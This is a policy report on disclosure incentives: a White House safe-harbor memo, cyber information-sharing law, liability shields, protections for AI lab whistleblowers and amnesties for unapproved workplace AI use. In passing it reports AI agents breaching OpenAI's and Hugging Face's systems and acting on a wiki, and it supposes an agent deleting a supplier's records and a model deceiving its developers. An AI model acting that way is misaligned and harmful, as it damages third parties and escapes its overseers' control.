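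Published accounts disagree about who would benefit. The think tank describes the recommendation as covering companies affected by AI-driven attacks. The task force argued that advances in AI may have made existing security standards outdated, so a company that met them could still fall victim. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published on a software vendor's website, says the policy covers AI companies that report critical incidents. The think tank's version is more likely to be right, because it matches what Reuters reported about the meeting and fits the task force's other proposals, which would protect operators of critical infrastructure from punitive action.

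The promise of "regulatory flexibility" is also vague. It could mean a smaller fine, more time to fix a problem or no investigation, and it is unclear whether each company would get 12 months after reporting or the whole offer would last 12 months. Companies rarely applied to the Justice Department's cartel program until the department told them exactly what they would get.

### The December memo

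A December 7 White House memo told federal agencies to "immediately review" their policies on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to take lawful steps to encourage voluntary information sharing with the government and within industry, according to Geller (2026) in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. The request is aimed particularly at essential industries such as power, water, health and transportation, according to The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector* (2026).

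The memo, which officials call a safe harbor, instructs agencies to build one. They have 12 months to develop measures that limit the liability of people and companies who report voluntarily (정, 2026, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*). Until an agency acts, a company that reports has no definite protection. The memo also covers incidents that no law requires a company to disclose. Companies that report are still responsible for fixing their vulnerabilities and strengthening their defenses, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026).

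The memo seems to have been written for victims. It is meant to gather information about the threats companies face, and it concentrates on industries that hackers target. But the word "incidents" is broad enough that a lab whose own model had attacked somebody could also try to claim protection. A company can also be both the source of an attack and one of its victims, as OpenAI was in July when its agents compromised its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Each agency will have to decide whether such a company qualifies.

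Even a generous agency could offer only limited protection. A presidential memo can direct federal agencies, but it can't change a statute. This leaves three kinds of legal risk:

- **Private lawsuits:** Victims and customers can still sue, because an agency cannot waive other people's claims.
- **State law:** California and other states can still enforce their own AI laws.
- **Criminal law:** The president could tell federal prosecutors to hold back, much as the Justice Department did for security researchers in 2022, but 정 mentions no such instruction in the memo.

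Stan writes that a company could avoid "legal exposure" from an incident it reports. Given these limits, that can only mean exposure to federal regulators.

Relief from federal regulators may be enough to persuade a victim to report an attack. Suppose hackers get into a water company through a server it should have updated. Whether the company reports the attack or someone else reveals it, a regulator could fine it $2 million for the lapse, and lawsuits would cost another $1 million (all figures are invented). If there is a 40% chance that the attack will come out anyway, silence costs an average of $1.2 million. Reporting costs $3 million with the fine and $1 million without it, so a waiver persuades the company to report.

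A lab that has lost control of an agent would gain much less, because federal regulators have little to waive and the memo would not protect the lab from lawsuits, lost customers or angry legislators.

### The 2015 act

Congress can do what a memo can't, and it has already done so for one kind of report. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical information about cyber threats. (It has the same initials as the agency CISA but is a separate thing.)

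A bank that finds hackers' software on its servers, for example, can send the government a digital fingerprint of the software and the internet address it came from. As long as the bank follows the act's procedures, which include removing irrelevant personal information, nobody can sue it for sharing these details. The details are exempt from public records requests, and regulators generally can't use them to bring a case over the bank's lawful activities. The act also exempts such exchanges between competitors from antitrust law.

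The act removes the extra risk that comes from speaking up, but the bank remains responsible for its mistakes. Customers who lost money in the break-in can still sue the bank for poor security and prove their case with other evidence.

The safe harbor would protect only part of what a lab might report. A description of how an agent got through a company's defenses could count as information about a cyber threat, but an account of why the lab's staff missed the early signs, or why they let a test resume after an outage, probably would not. Other labs could learn at least as much from that account, but it would also be the most useful part of the report to a plaintiff's lawyer.

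Sources disagree about whether the act was still in force in December 2026. Stan writes that Congress let its protections lapse in January after a brief reinstatement. The act had first lapsed after September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it until the end of January 2026, which probably explains Stan's date. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, reported on November 2 that a temporary extension would run out in December, and 정 gives the date as December 11. Geller, writing on December 8, treats the law's expiry as a future possibility. The protections were therefore in force when the White House sent its memo but were due to end four days later.

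These repeated short extensions weaken the act, because a company that discovers an attack in December might finish investigating in February, when the protection may no longer exist. A coalition of 35 industry groups has asked Congress to renew the law. If Congress doesn't, the memo cannot replace its protection, since no agency can bar a customer's lawsuit.

### The dispute over a liability shield

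Two months before the memo, the administration had appeared to reject any protection for labs. In a CNBC interview on September 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not become a "liability shield" for them. Pringle (2026), in *Scott Bessent*, reports that Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face breach and said labs could slow down whenever they liked. In his view, labs were warning of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking the government to relieve them of liability, which he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people."

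Bessent's refusal is compatible with the memo if the memo mainly protects victims. He refused to take over the labs' responsibility for harm caused by their own models, but he did not object to sparing a hacked power company a fine.

Bessent's account of what the labs wanted is harder to confirm. The 10% figure came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who gave it as the upper limit of a risk he called low. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on labs to slow down and suggesting that the US government help coordinate safety standards and make them legally binding. Sam Altman of OpenAI also said that governments should put guardrails around the technology.

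In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require AI developers, and the businesses that run and use their models, to secure the systems they control. It says its investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows why the whole industry needs stronger standards. On pacing, it proposes combining collective action among labs with government intervention.

In these documents and statements, the labs argue that no company can make AI safe alone. They say a company that slows down loses ground to its rivals, so they need rules that bind everybody, and perhaps permission to coordinate, because an agreement among competitors to slow down could otherwise look like a cartel. They do not ask here to be excused from paying for the harm a model does.

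Zephyr Teachout still thinks the labs' requests amount to an escape from the law. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she lists what AI companies have sought: immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator only for AI, and federal rules that override the states'. She suspects Section 230, the law that has protected internet platforms from many lawsuits for 30 years, led them to expect special treatment. She writes that immunity could be worth trillions of dollars to them and that a new regulator would be easier to control than old laws.

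Teachout mainly argues that liability prevents harm. Investors won't fund a product likely to bring ruinous lawsuits, so companies don't build it. Liability also brings hidden dangers to light. Lawsuits over missing warnings, for example, forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had overlooked. And because state attorneys general and private citizens can all sue, an industry that captures one federal agency still has to answer to them.

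The claim about investors is the weakest part of this argument, since investors have kept funding labs whose staff warn of extinction. The claim about disclosure has better support. Among companies hit by cyberattacks, those in industries with a high risk of litigation were more likely to disclose the attacks. But European companies confessed to fewer cartels after lawsuits became easier, so liability can also discourage disclosure. The effect of liability depends largely on whether lawsuits punish concealment more heavily than confession.

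Teachout also says that companies don't need permission to collude in order to share safety information. SAFE is evidence for her claim, because more than 120 organizations, some of them competitors, joined an alliance to exchange incident reports without first getting a new antitrust exemption. The labs' worry about antitrust law is more reasonable for an agreement to slow down research.

### Protecting the report without excusing the harm

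People arguing about a "liability shield" often confuse protection that stops others from using a company's report against it with protection that cancels what the company owes for the incident.

Suppose a lab's agent deletes a supplier's records and causes $5 million in damage. The supplier doesn't know whose agent did it and has a 20% chance of finding out. If the supplier finds out before the lab reports it, the lab pays the $5 million and loses another $4 million to punitive damages and lost customers. Silence costs the lab an average of $1.8 million. A lab that reports avoids the extra $4 million.

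| What the law does | Average cost of reporting | Does the lab report? |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the supplier obtain and use the report | $5 million | No |
| Keeps the report confidential and out of court, but lets the supplier sue if it finds other evidence | $1 million | Yes |
| Bars the supplier from suing | Nothing | Yes |

If the lawsuit is barred, the lab reports the incident, but the supplier bears the whole loss and the lab has less reason to prevent the next incident. Protecting only the report is enough to get the lab to report. This lowers the lab's expected payment from $1.8 million to $1 million, which weakens its incentive to be careful, but by much less than barring the lawsuit does.

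The supplier might reasonably object to both. If the report stays confidential, there is an 80% chance that the supplier will never learn who deleted its records, and it may not be able to prevent a repeat. SAFE requires members to tell affected organizations as soon as possible, but the lab in this example would then have to pay the full $5 million, and staying silent would be cheaper unless the chance of discovery were above about 56%. A voluntary scheme that treats victims fairly may therefore miss the incidents that victims haven't noticed. Anthropic did tell organizations that had noticed nothing, but other labs may not do the same.

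A law could encourage the lab to disclose by fining it for silence instead of forgiving the harm. With a 20% chance of discovery, the fine in this example would have to exceed $16 million to make telling the supplier cheaper than staying silent. California's maximum of $1 million is far too low, and its law would not cover deleted records anyway. The EU's maximum for a large lab would be more than enough if the EU's reporting duty applied.

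## Lab employees who report their employer

A fine for staying silent deters a lab only if the authorities might learn what it is hiding. When an incident has left no traces outside the company, they will probably have to learn about it from an employee. An employee who talks takes three separate risks:

- The employer may fire, demote or blacklist them.
- The employer may sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing trade secrets.
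- Prosecutors may charge them if they took part in the wrongdoing.

Most laws and bills on AI whistleblowers address retaliation, and some also limit lawsuits for breach of confidentiality. Hardly any offer employees immunity for their own part in the conduct they report.

### What happened to Bradley Birkenfeld

Birkenfeld, the UBS banker whose disclosures led to the IRS's campaign against offshore accounts, had helped rich Americans hide money. In 2007 his lawyers asked the Justice Department for immunity. The department refused, but he still talked to it, the IRS, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Senate investigators.

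Birkenfeld pleaded guilty in 2008 to conspiring to defraud the United States, and a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. His biggest client, the property developer Igor Olenicoff, received probation. Prosecutors acknowledged that they would probably not have uncovered the scheme without Birkenfeld, but said he had concealed his work for Olenicoff and might have avoided prosecution if he had been open about it. Birkenfeld's supporters reply that he told the Senate about Olenicoff, and that he wanted a subpoena before naming clients to the Justice Department because Swiss law made it a crime to reveal them.

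In September 2012, weeks after Birkenfeld left prison, the IRS paid him $104 million. A 2006 law entitles informants in large tax cases to between 15% and 30% of what the government collects. The IRS can reduce the award if the informant planned and initiated the evasion, and must deny it if the informant was convicted for that role. Birkenfeld had been convicted but still qualified, presumably because others had designed the scheme.

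Two agencies treated the same disclosures in opposite ways, so a banker at another Swiss bank could have expected either treatment. An informant who took part in the wrongdoing needs a binding answer about immunity from the authority that can prosecute before talking. That authority can reasonably demand a complete account in return, since an informant who protects a favorite client is still hiding part of the crime. But it should say what a complete account includes and help with any secrecy laws that prevent the informant from giving one. A reward can't replace a binding answer given beforehand, because it arrives years later, if at all.

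### Do rewards produce useful tips?

Health care offers some evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to report their employers. The US government pays many medical bills, and the False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds it studied in health care and 14% in other industries. Other differences between the industries could explain part of that gap. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that larger financial incentives led to more lawsuits under the act. A higher share of suits also ended in settlements, so the extra suits were not mostly worthless.

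Rewards also attract many useless tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It paid $255 million to 47 whistleblowers that year, mostly for older tips.

Rewards set as a share of penalties would work badly for AI under current US law. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, so a 15% to 30% share would be at most $150,000 to $300,000, which is less than many lab employees earn in a year. A near miss that broke no law would produce no penalty and so no reward.

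### OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 open letter

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he had to sign an agreement not to disparage the company if he wanted to keep his equity. The equity was worth about $1.7 million, according to Gantt in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on these agreements, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

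That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared were legal.

Whistleblowers also wrote to the SEC, alleging that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower awards, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

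An unenforceable confidentiality agreement can still silence employees, because they may not know it is unenforceable. The SEC therefore treats imposing such an agreement as a violation, whether or not it silences anyone. Sayidali and colleagues report that one case under this rule ended in an $18 million penalty. But the rule protects reports to the SEC, so it helps a lab employee only if the problem involves securities law.

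Federal trade secret law has a similar limit. Since 2016 it has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but legal can't rely on this protection.

### What the law protects now

The table compares the two main laws with the leading federal bill.

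| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, plus all employees who report lawbreaking | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others with a work connection | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of law | A breach of the AI Act | A violation of federal law, a security vulnerability, or a substantial danger that the company failed to address properly |
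| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | The employer, a national authority or the EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public | A manager, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress |
| Secrecy agreements | The developer may not make contracts that prevent these reports | The reporter isn't liable for breaching secrecy if the disclosure reasonably seemed necessary | The employer can't enforce them against a protected report |
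| Immunity for the reporter's own part | None | None | None |

#### California

SB 53 leaves it unclear who counts as "responsible" for the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the phrase could cover everyone who works on information security or only part of a safety team. The law excludes contractors, although labs often hire them to test models. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* points out that early drafts included them.

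SB 53 protects employees who report a danger that breaks no law only if they believe a single incident could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. New York's general whistleblower law covers reports of a serious danger to even one person. SB 53 would probably not have protected an OpenAI employee who told California's attorney general about the agents on DseWiki, because the agents had neither clearly broken the law nor threatened a catastrophe.

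SB 53 is more useful when a lab breaks its own promises. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Any employee can report a violation of these duties or a failure to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send the reporter monthly updates. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that officers and directors must see the reports at least quarterly, except any officer or director accused in them.

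An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, ask the court for an injunction and recover legal fees. But the state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, which wouldn't deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. People can report anonymously and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects whistleblowers' relatives who might suffer reprisals at work, which LawAI considers important in the Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI.

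Under the directive, a whistleblower can go public if the authorities have failed to act or if there is an imminent danger to the public. But the directive covers only reports about breaches of EU law, so it may not cover misbehavior by a model the lab has never put on the market. It is also unclear how much the directive would help an engineer fired in San Francisco.

#### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill went to a Senate committee and was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment was still a proposal in late August.

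Under the Grassley bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court after 180 days, as the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains. An employee who wins would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and damages. They would need to show only that their report contributed to the retaliation.

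The bill's weakest part is its condition that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, argue that an employer could point to any response, however superficial, and claim that the employee had no protection. They propose a dozen amendments, including fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation. None of the amendments would give immunity to an employee who took part in the wrongdoing.

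A rival proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect only reports of violations of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Lori Trahan's office. For three years, the act would also override state laws aimed at AI model development. If courts decide that those laws include SB 53's whistleblower rules, some California employees could lose protection for reporting dangers that don't involve a violation of the law.

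The lack of immunity matters less while few AI rules carry criminal penalties, but it already affects some people. Joseph Sullivan's conviction showed that someone who helps a company mislead the FTC can be guilty of a crime. A colleague who had helped prepare false statements would need immunity before reporting them. Antitrust law offers a model, since individuals who confess to a cartel before the authorities learn of it can escape prosecution.

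An engineer who causes an accident has a similar problem with her employer. If she misconfigures a test, lets an agent reach the internet and then reports it, the company can fire her and say it was for the mistake, not the report. Protection against retaliation leaves a court to decide why she was fired. The airlines' reporting programs avoid this dispute by limiting in advance what an employer can do about the mistake itself.

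### Employees who spoke out in 2026

Few whistleblowing cases against labs have reached the courts. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in California. He alleges that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns inside the company about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. He also alleges that trying to put guardrails on Grok's development made him a target for the company's leaders, according to Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026).

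Sayidali and colleagues describe a dispute at OpenAI that shows how hard retaliation is to prove. In January the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the accusation.

Government employees have stronger protection, because federal law has long covered their reports of substantial and specific dangers. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes a man whose data showed that an AI tool was hurting veterans' claims. The Department of Veterans Affairs approved his blog and later let him go.

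Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was the best-known departure of the year, but it revealed no hidden incident. He warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but feared that it might. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key employees who remained at the company publicly endorsed his warning. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that his resignation helped motivate a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety.

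The people who told Reuters how OpenAI had handled the wiki incident did more to inform the public about a specific event. Yet neither SB 53 nor the Grassley bill explicitly protects employees who talk to the press. Staff of outside evaluators are also poorly protected. Employees of Irregular, the contractor behind the faulty test environment, may have known about incidents at four labs. But as Irregular's employees, they would probably have had no claim against a lab that retaliated, for example by demanding their removal from its projects. Gitau and colleagues would extend the Grassley bill to anyone with access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement.

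### How employees change the company's choice

Protecting employees who report incidents can make a lab more willing to disclose them. The lab in the earlier example discloses only if it puts its chance of being caught above 60%. If 20 employees know about an incident and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 18%, and the lab stays silent. If better protection raises each employee's chance to 5%, that chance rises to about 64%, and the lab discloses.

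Employees don't really decide independently, as Uber's 31 silent insiders showed, so the true increase would probably be smaller. The lab can also respond by telling fewer people. If only 10 employees know, the chance that someone reports falls to about 40%, and staying silent is again the lab's better option. This would hurt safety as well as disclosure, because fewer people could notice what had gone wrong.

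An AI regulator would have to decide, as the FAA did with the airlines, whether an employee's report disqualifies the company from leniency. If it doesn't, the company can wait to disclose a problem until an employee reports it. In 2024 the Justice Department adopted a compromise for corporate crime. A company that receives an internal complaint can still qualify for leniency if it discloses the matter within 120 days, even if the employee has already gone to the department. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule with a shorter deadline, so that employees could raise a problem internally first without giving the company unlimited time to conceal it.

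### Leaks, mistakes and shares

Whistleblowers may reveal dangerous information. A report that a model can help design a weapon could include the model's instructions for designing it, and a report could also expose trade secrets that a foreign government wants. This is a good reason to restrict where employees can send technical details, but not to stop them from telling a regulator, since they can usually describe a danger without including the instructions. California's *SB 53* exempts whistleblowers' reports from public records requests, though LawAI notes that the law doesn't require the attorney general's channel to keep whistleblowers' identities confidential.

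Going public is riskier than using official channels. Gitau and colleagues would protect employees who go public only if official channels had failed or were clearly useless, or if the danger was serious and imminent, and they would never protect the disclosure of classified information. A frightened employee would still have to judge whether a danger is imminent. A safer rule would protect the disclosure of only those details the public needs to understand the danger.

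Employees can also be wrong. An engineer might see a model deceive its developers without knowing that another team had designed the test to provoke deception. Or she might report that the company failed to disclose an incident when it had in fact done so. SB 53 protects employees who make mistaken reports if they had reasonable cause to believe them. Requiring proof would prevent some false alarms, but few employees can prove anything before an authority has investigated. Labs can prevent the second kind of mistake by telling staff which incidents they have reported.

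Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of their report, as a California law already requires. This would make weak reports more attractive, because an employee who expects to lose their job for poor work could file one to make firing them harder. The employer could still rebut the presumption with evidence, so honest employees would probably gain more than dishonest ones. But managers would have to keep careful records.

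The way labs pay their employees makes it harder to protect those who report. Gitau and colleagues put the median self-reported pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. Employees often can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale, so the company can punish them without firing them. Courts also disagree about whether lost unvested shares count as back pay. For an engineer paid half in equity, double back pay based on salary alone would only replace the full pay they lost, leaving nothing extra to deter the employer. Explicitly including equity in back pay would fix this. Gitau and colleagues also want to protect employees' visas, because foreign staff who lose their jobs may have to leave the country.

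Laws against retaliation cannot protect employees from losing money when their own report lowers the share price. If an engineer owns $5 million in shares and her report lowers the company's value by 5%, she loses $250,000 even if her employer does not retaliate. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising its valuation, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. But owning shares can also give employees a reason to press the company to disclose a hidden incident early, if they expect it to come out anyway and lower the share price more later.

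## Workplace amnesties for unapproved AI use

Employees sometimes hide their own AI use. In 2023 Samsung discovered that staff had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, and it banned generative AI tools, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Some consultants now recommend a gentler response to unapproved tools, or shadow AI, in which employers offer an amnesty to staff who disclose what they use.

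### How common is shadow AI?

The best survey is the University of Melbourne's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including over 32,000 workers by Melbourne Business School's count. The accounting firm KPMG, which sells advice on shadow AI, paid for part of the work, but the university team ran it independently.

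The researchers surveyed employees who used AI at work. Of these, 44% said they had at least once used it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 56% said they had at least once used it without knowing whether they were allowed to. When asked how often they had "avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work", 61% gave an answer other than "never", with 19% answering "rarely" and about 42% saying they did it at least sometimes.

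None of these questions measures shadow AI exactly, because an employee can break a policy by entering the wrong data into an approved tool, or hide the use of a tool that the employer provides. Many employees also worked without a rule on AI. Only 41% said their employer had a policy guiding the use of generative AI, and another 6% said their employer had banned it. The answers date from 2024, and the researchers suspect that people understated their misuse even though the survey was anonymous.

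Vendors paid for most of the other surveys. The figures below come from *Detecting Shadow AI*, Almassian (2025), in *Why Smart Companies Are Granting AI Immunity to Their Employees*, MarketingProfs, TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* and Digital Today.

| Who ran the survey | Sample | Unapproved use | Openness about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024 | 31,000 people | 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work | 52% of AI users were reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks |
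| Software AG, a software company | 6,000 knowledge workers | Half used tools their company had not approved | 46% would carry on even if their employer banned the tools |
| Cybernews, a security news site, August 2025 | 1,003 employed US adults | 59% used tools their employer had not approved | 57% said their direct manager knew and supported it |
| PagerDuty, a software company, 2026 | Office professionals | 66% had used AI they thought their employer did not permit | A third of those who used AI for work would deliberately not tell a manager |

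More recently, Hale (2026) reported in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* that half of workers used unapproved tools every month. The surveys disagree partly because "not approved" and "not permitted" mean different things. A tool that nobody has reviewed is unapproved, but using it may not break any rule.

The Cybernews result also suggests that employees often hide shadow AI only from the IT department. An amnesty would therefore have to cover managers who knew and said nothing. It may have to cover the people who announce the amnesty too, because executives and senior managers were the most likely to use unapproved tools.

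Banning AI doesn't seem to prevent risky use. About half of the AI users in the Melbourne survey had put sensitive company information or copyrighted material into public AI tools. This was most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67%) and least common where it had no policy (33%). Gillespie and colleagues take this as a sign that bans may be ineffective. The difference may partly reflect which employers impose bans, since those with the most sensitive data are probably the most likely to do so, and some, like Samsung, did so because of a leak.

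### How an amnesty works

Suppose a recruiter has been pasting job applications into her personal chatbot account and asking it to rank the candidates. Her employer then announces an amnesty like those described in TechTarget's *4 strategic approaches to effective shadow AI governance* and Compliance Podcast Network's *The 30-Day Shadow-AI Amnesty*.

The chief executive first promises all staff that nobody will suffer for disclosing unapproved AI use before a deadline. The promise should be in writing, so that a manager can't reinterpret it later. The disclosure window lasts 30 days in one version and one to two months in the other.

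The recruiter then fills in a short form, naming the tool and saying what she uses it for, what data she enters and how it helps her. The employer may also ask what decisions the tool influences and whether anyone checks its output. A long or legalistic form would put people off, and the company can investigate later.

A committee from the legal, personnel, IT and risk departments sorts the forms by risk. It can approve a tool, replace it with a safer one or shut down its use, and it then tells staff its decision. The recruiter's use would rank near the top because it involves personal data and affects who gets a job, and the recruiter would probably have to stop at once. A colleague's use of a chatbot for advertising slogans would rank near the bottom.

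Compliance Podcast Network adds that an amnesty doesn't remove the consequences of "reckless or prohibited conduct". This exception could void the amnesty, because an employer that bans unapproved tools has already prohibited everything the amnesty is meant to reveal. Staff need to see a short list of exclusions in advance, such as selling customer data or continuing to use a tool after the committee has shut it down.

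### What an employer can't forgive

An employer that promises not to discipline the recruiter still can't waive the rights of the applicants whose details she uploaded. TechTarget warns that exposing personal data to AI tools can violate the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and the US health privacy law, HIPAA. Fortune (2025) describes one use of AI that helped treat patients faster but violated HIPAA, because the required agreements with outside suppliers didn't cover the models. Clients may also have contracts that restrict where their information goes.

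A company may first learn of a leak from an employee's disclosure form. It can't ignore the leak, because state breach-notification laws may apply. Pasting a file into a chatbot won't always count as a breach, so a lawyer has to look at each serious case. If there is a duty to notify, the company can protect the employee's job but can't keep the leak secret. Executives who conceal a breach can face criminal charges, and Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, was convicted for covering up the company's 2016 breach.

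TechTarget suggests that employers could accept anonymous forms. Anonymity would encourage people to admit to the worst leaks, but the company would struggle to work out which clients it had to warn. A better compromise is for the committee to know the names but keep them from the employee's manager, unless the law or an investigation requires otherwise.

### Do amnesties work?

The evidence consists of advice and consultants' anecdotes. Almassian writes that the smartest companies are launching AI amnesties but names none, and none of the other guides names an employer that has published its results.

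Armbruster, a consultancy that offers a template for the form, reports that one client got a 94% response rate. Even if correct, that rate would include any employees who falsely answered "none". *Case Study* (2025) describes a large, unnamed financial company where more than 2,000 employees used unauthorized AI tools on personal devices. According to its title, the company eliminated this use in 30 days. That would be very hard to check, because an employer usually can't see what people do on their own devices.

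An employer could test its amnesty by comparing the disclosure forms with its network records. If 400 people had visited unapproved AI sites from work computers and 100 of them disclosed it, the amnesty would have reached a quarter of the users the company could see. The disclosure rate would probably be lower among people using their own phones, since some of them chose those devices to avoid detection.

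### Why people stay silent when nobody will punish them

In the disclosure inequality, an amnesty removes the official penalty but leaves the collateral harms, which are larger than the penalty for many employees.

In a survey reported in BetaNews' *Shadow AI?*, 30% of workers said they hid their AI use because they feared they could lose their job over it. Some may fear dismissal for breaking a rule, which an amnesty can rule out. Others may fear seeming replaceable, and a promise not to punish them doesn't stop their boss from giving their work to the AI.

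Employees may also expect disclosure to raise their targets. TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’* quotes a worker who had done about two weeks' work in an hour and wondered whether to tell the boss. If a report that used to take ten hours now takes two, an analyst who admits it may have to write five reports instead of one for the same salary. TechTarget's form makes this worse by asking how the tool benefits the user. The company can use honest answers to decide which tools to buy, but also how much more work to assign. An employer could promise not to use the forms to set targets or choose whom to lay off, though employees might reasonably doubt that it would ignore what it had learned.

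Workers also hide AI use out of embarrassment. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), an interview study of people who used AI at work, found that they concealed signs of it because of stigma and fear of colleagues' judgment. The concealment also kept colleagues from learning useful techniques from each other. The fear has some basis. According to *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a 2025 study by Reif and colleagues found that people saw employees who used AI help as less competent, less motivated and less hireable than those who got help from other people.

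### What admitting AI use does to trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona tested this fear in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers, legal analysts and investors. They compared how much participants trusted people or companies that disclosed using AI with how much they trusted those that didn't. Disclosure reduced trust in every experiment. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results:

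- Students trusted a professor 16% less on learning that he or she had used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted companies 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after they disclosed it.

Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the output. Participants who liked technology reacted slightly less strongly. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) attributes the loss of trust to people's continued expectation of human effort in writing and thinking, which makes work done with AI seem less legitimate.

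Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use. This gives employees a reason to disclose, but only if they expect to be found out. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in an employee by 20 points and exposure lowers it by 30 (the second figure is invented). An employee who cares only about trust would then do better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann found the same drop in a follow-up experiment and a replication. Other researchers' results are more mixed. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), for example, disclosure raised readers' trust in research summaries, perhaps because scientists increasingly expect disclosure and see it as a sign of integrity.

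Two studies of programmers come closest to an ordinary workplace. At a large Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The whole difference came from reviewers who didn't use AI themselves. Only 41% of the company's engineers had adopted AI.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same penalty at Microsoft, where 98% of participants used AI to write code. In late 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly labeled each piece as the work of a junior or senior engineer who had or hadn't used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author, and the results ruled out a penalty as large as the Chinese one. The same reviewers rated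 code lower when it was labeled as a junior engineer's work, so the experiment could detect bias.

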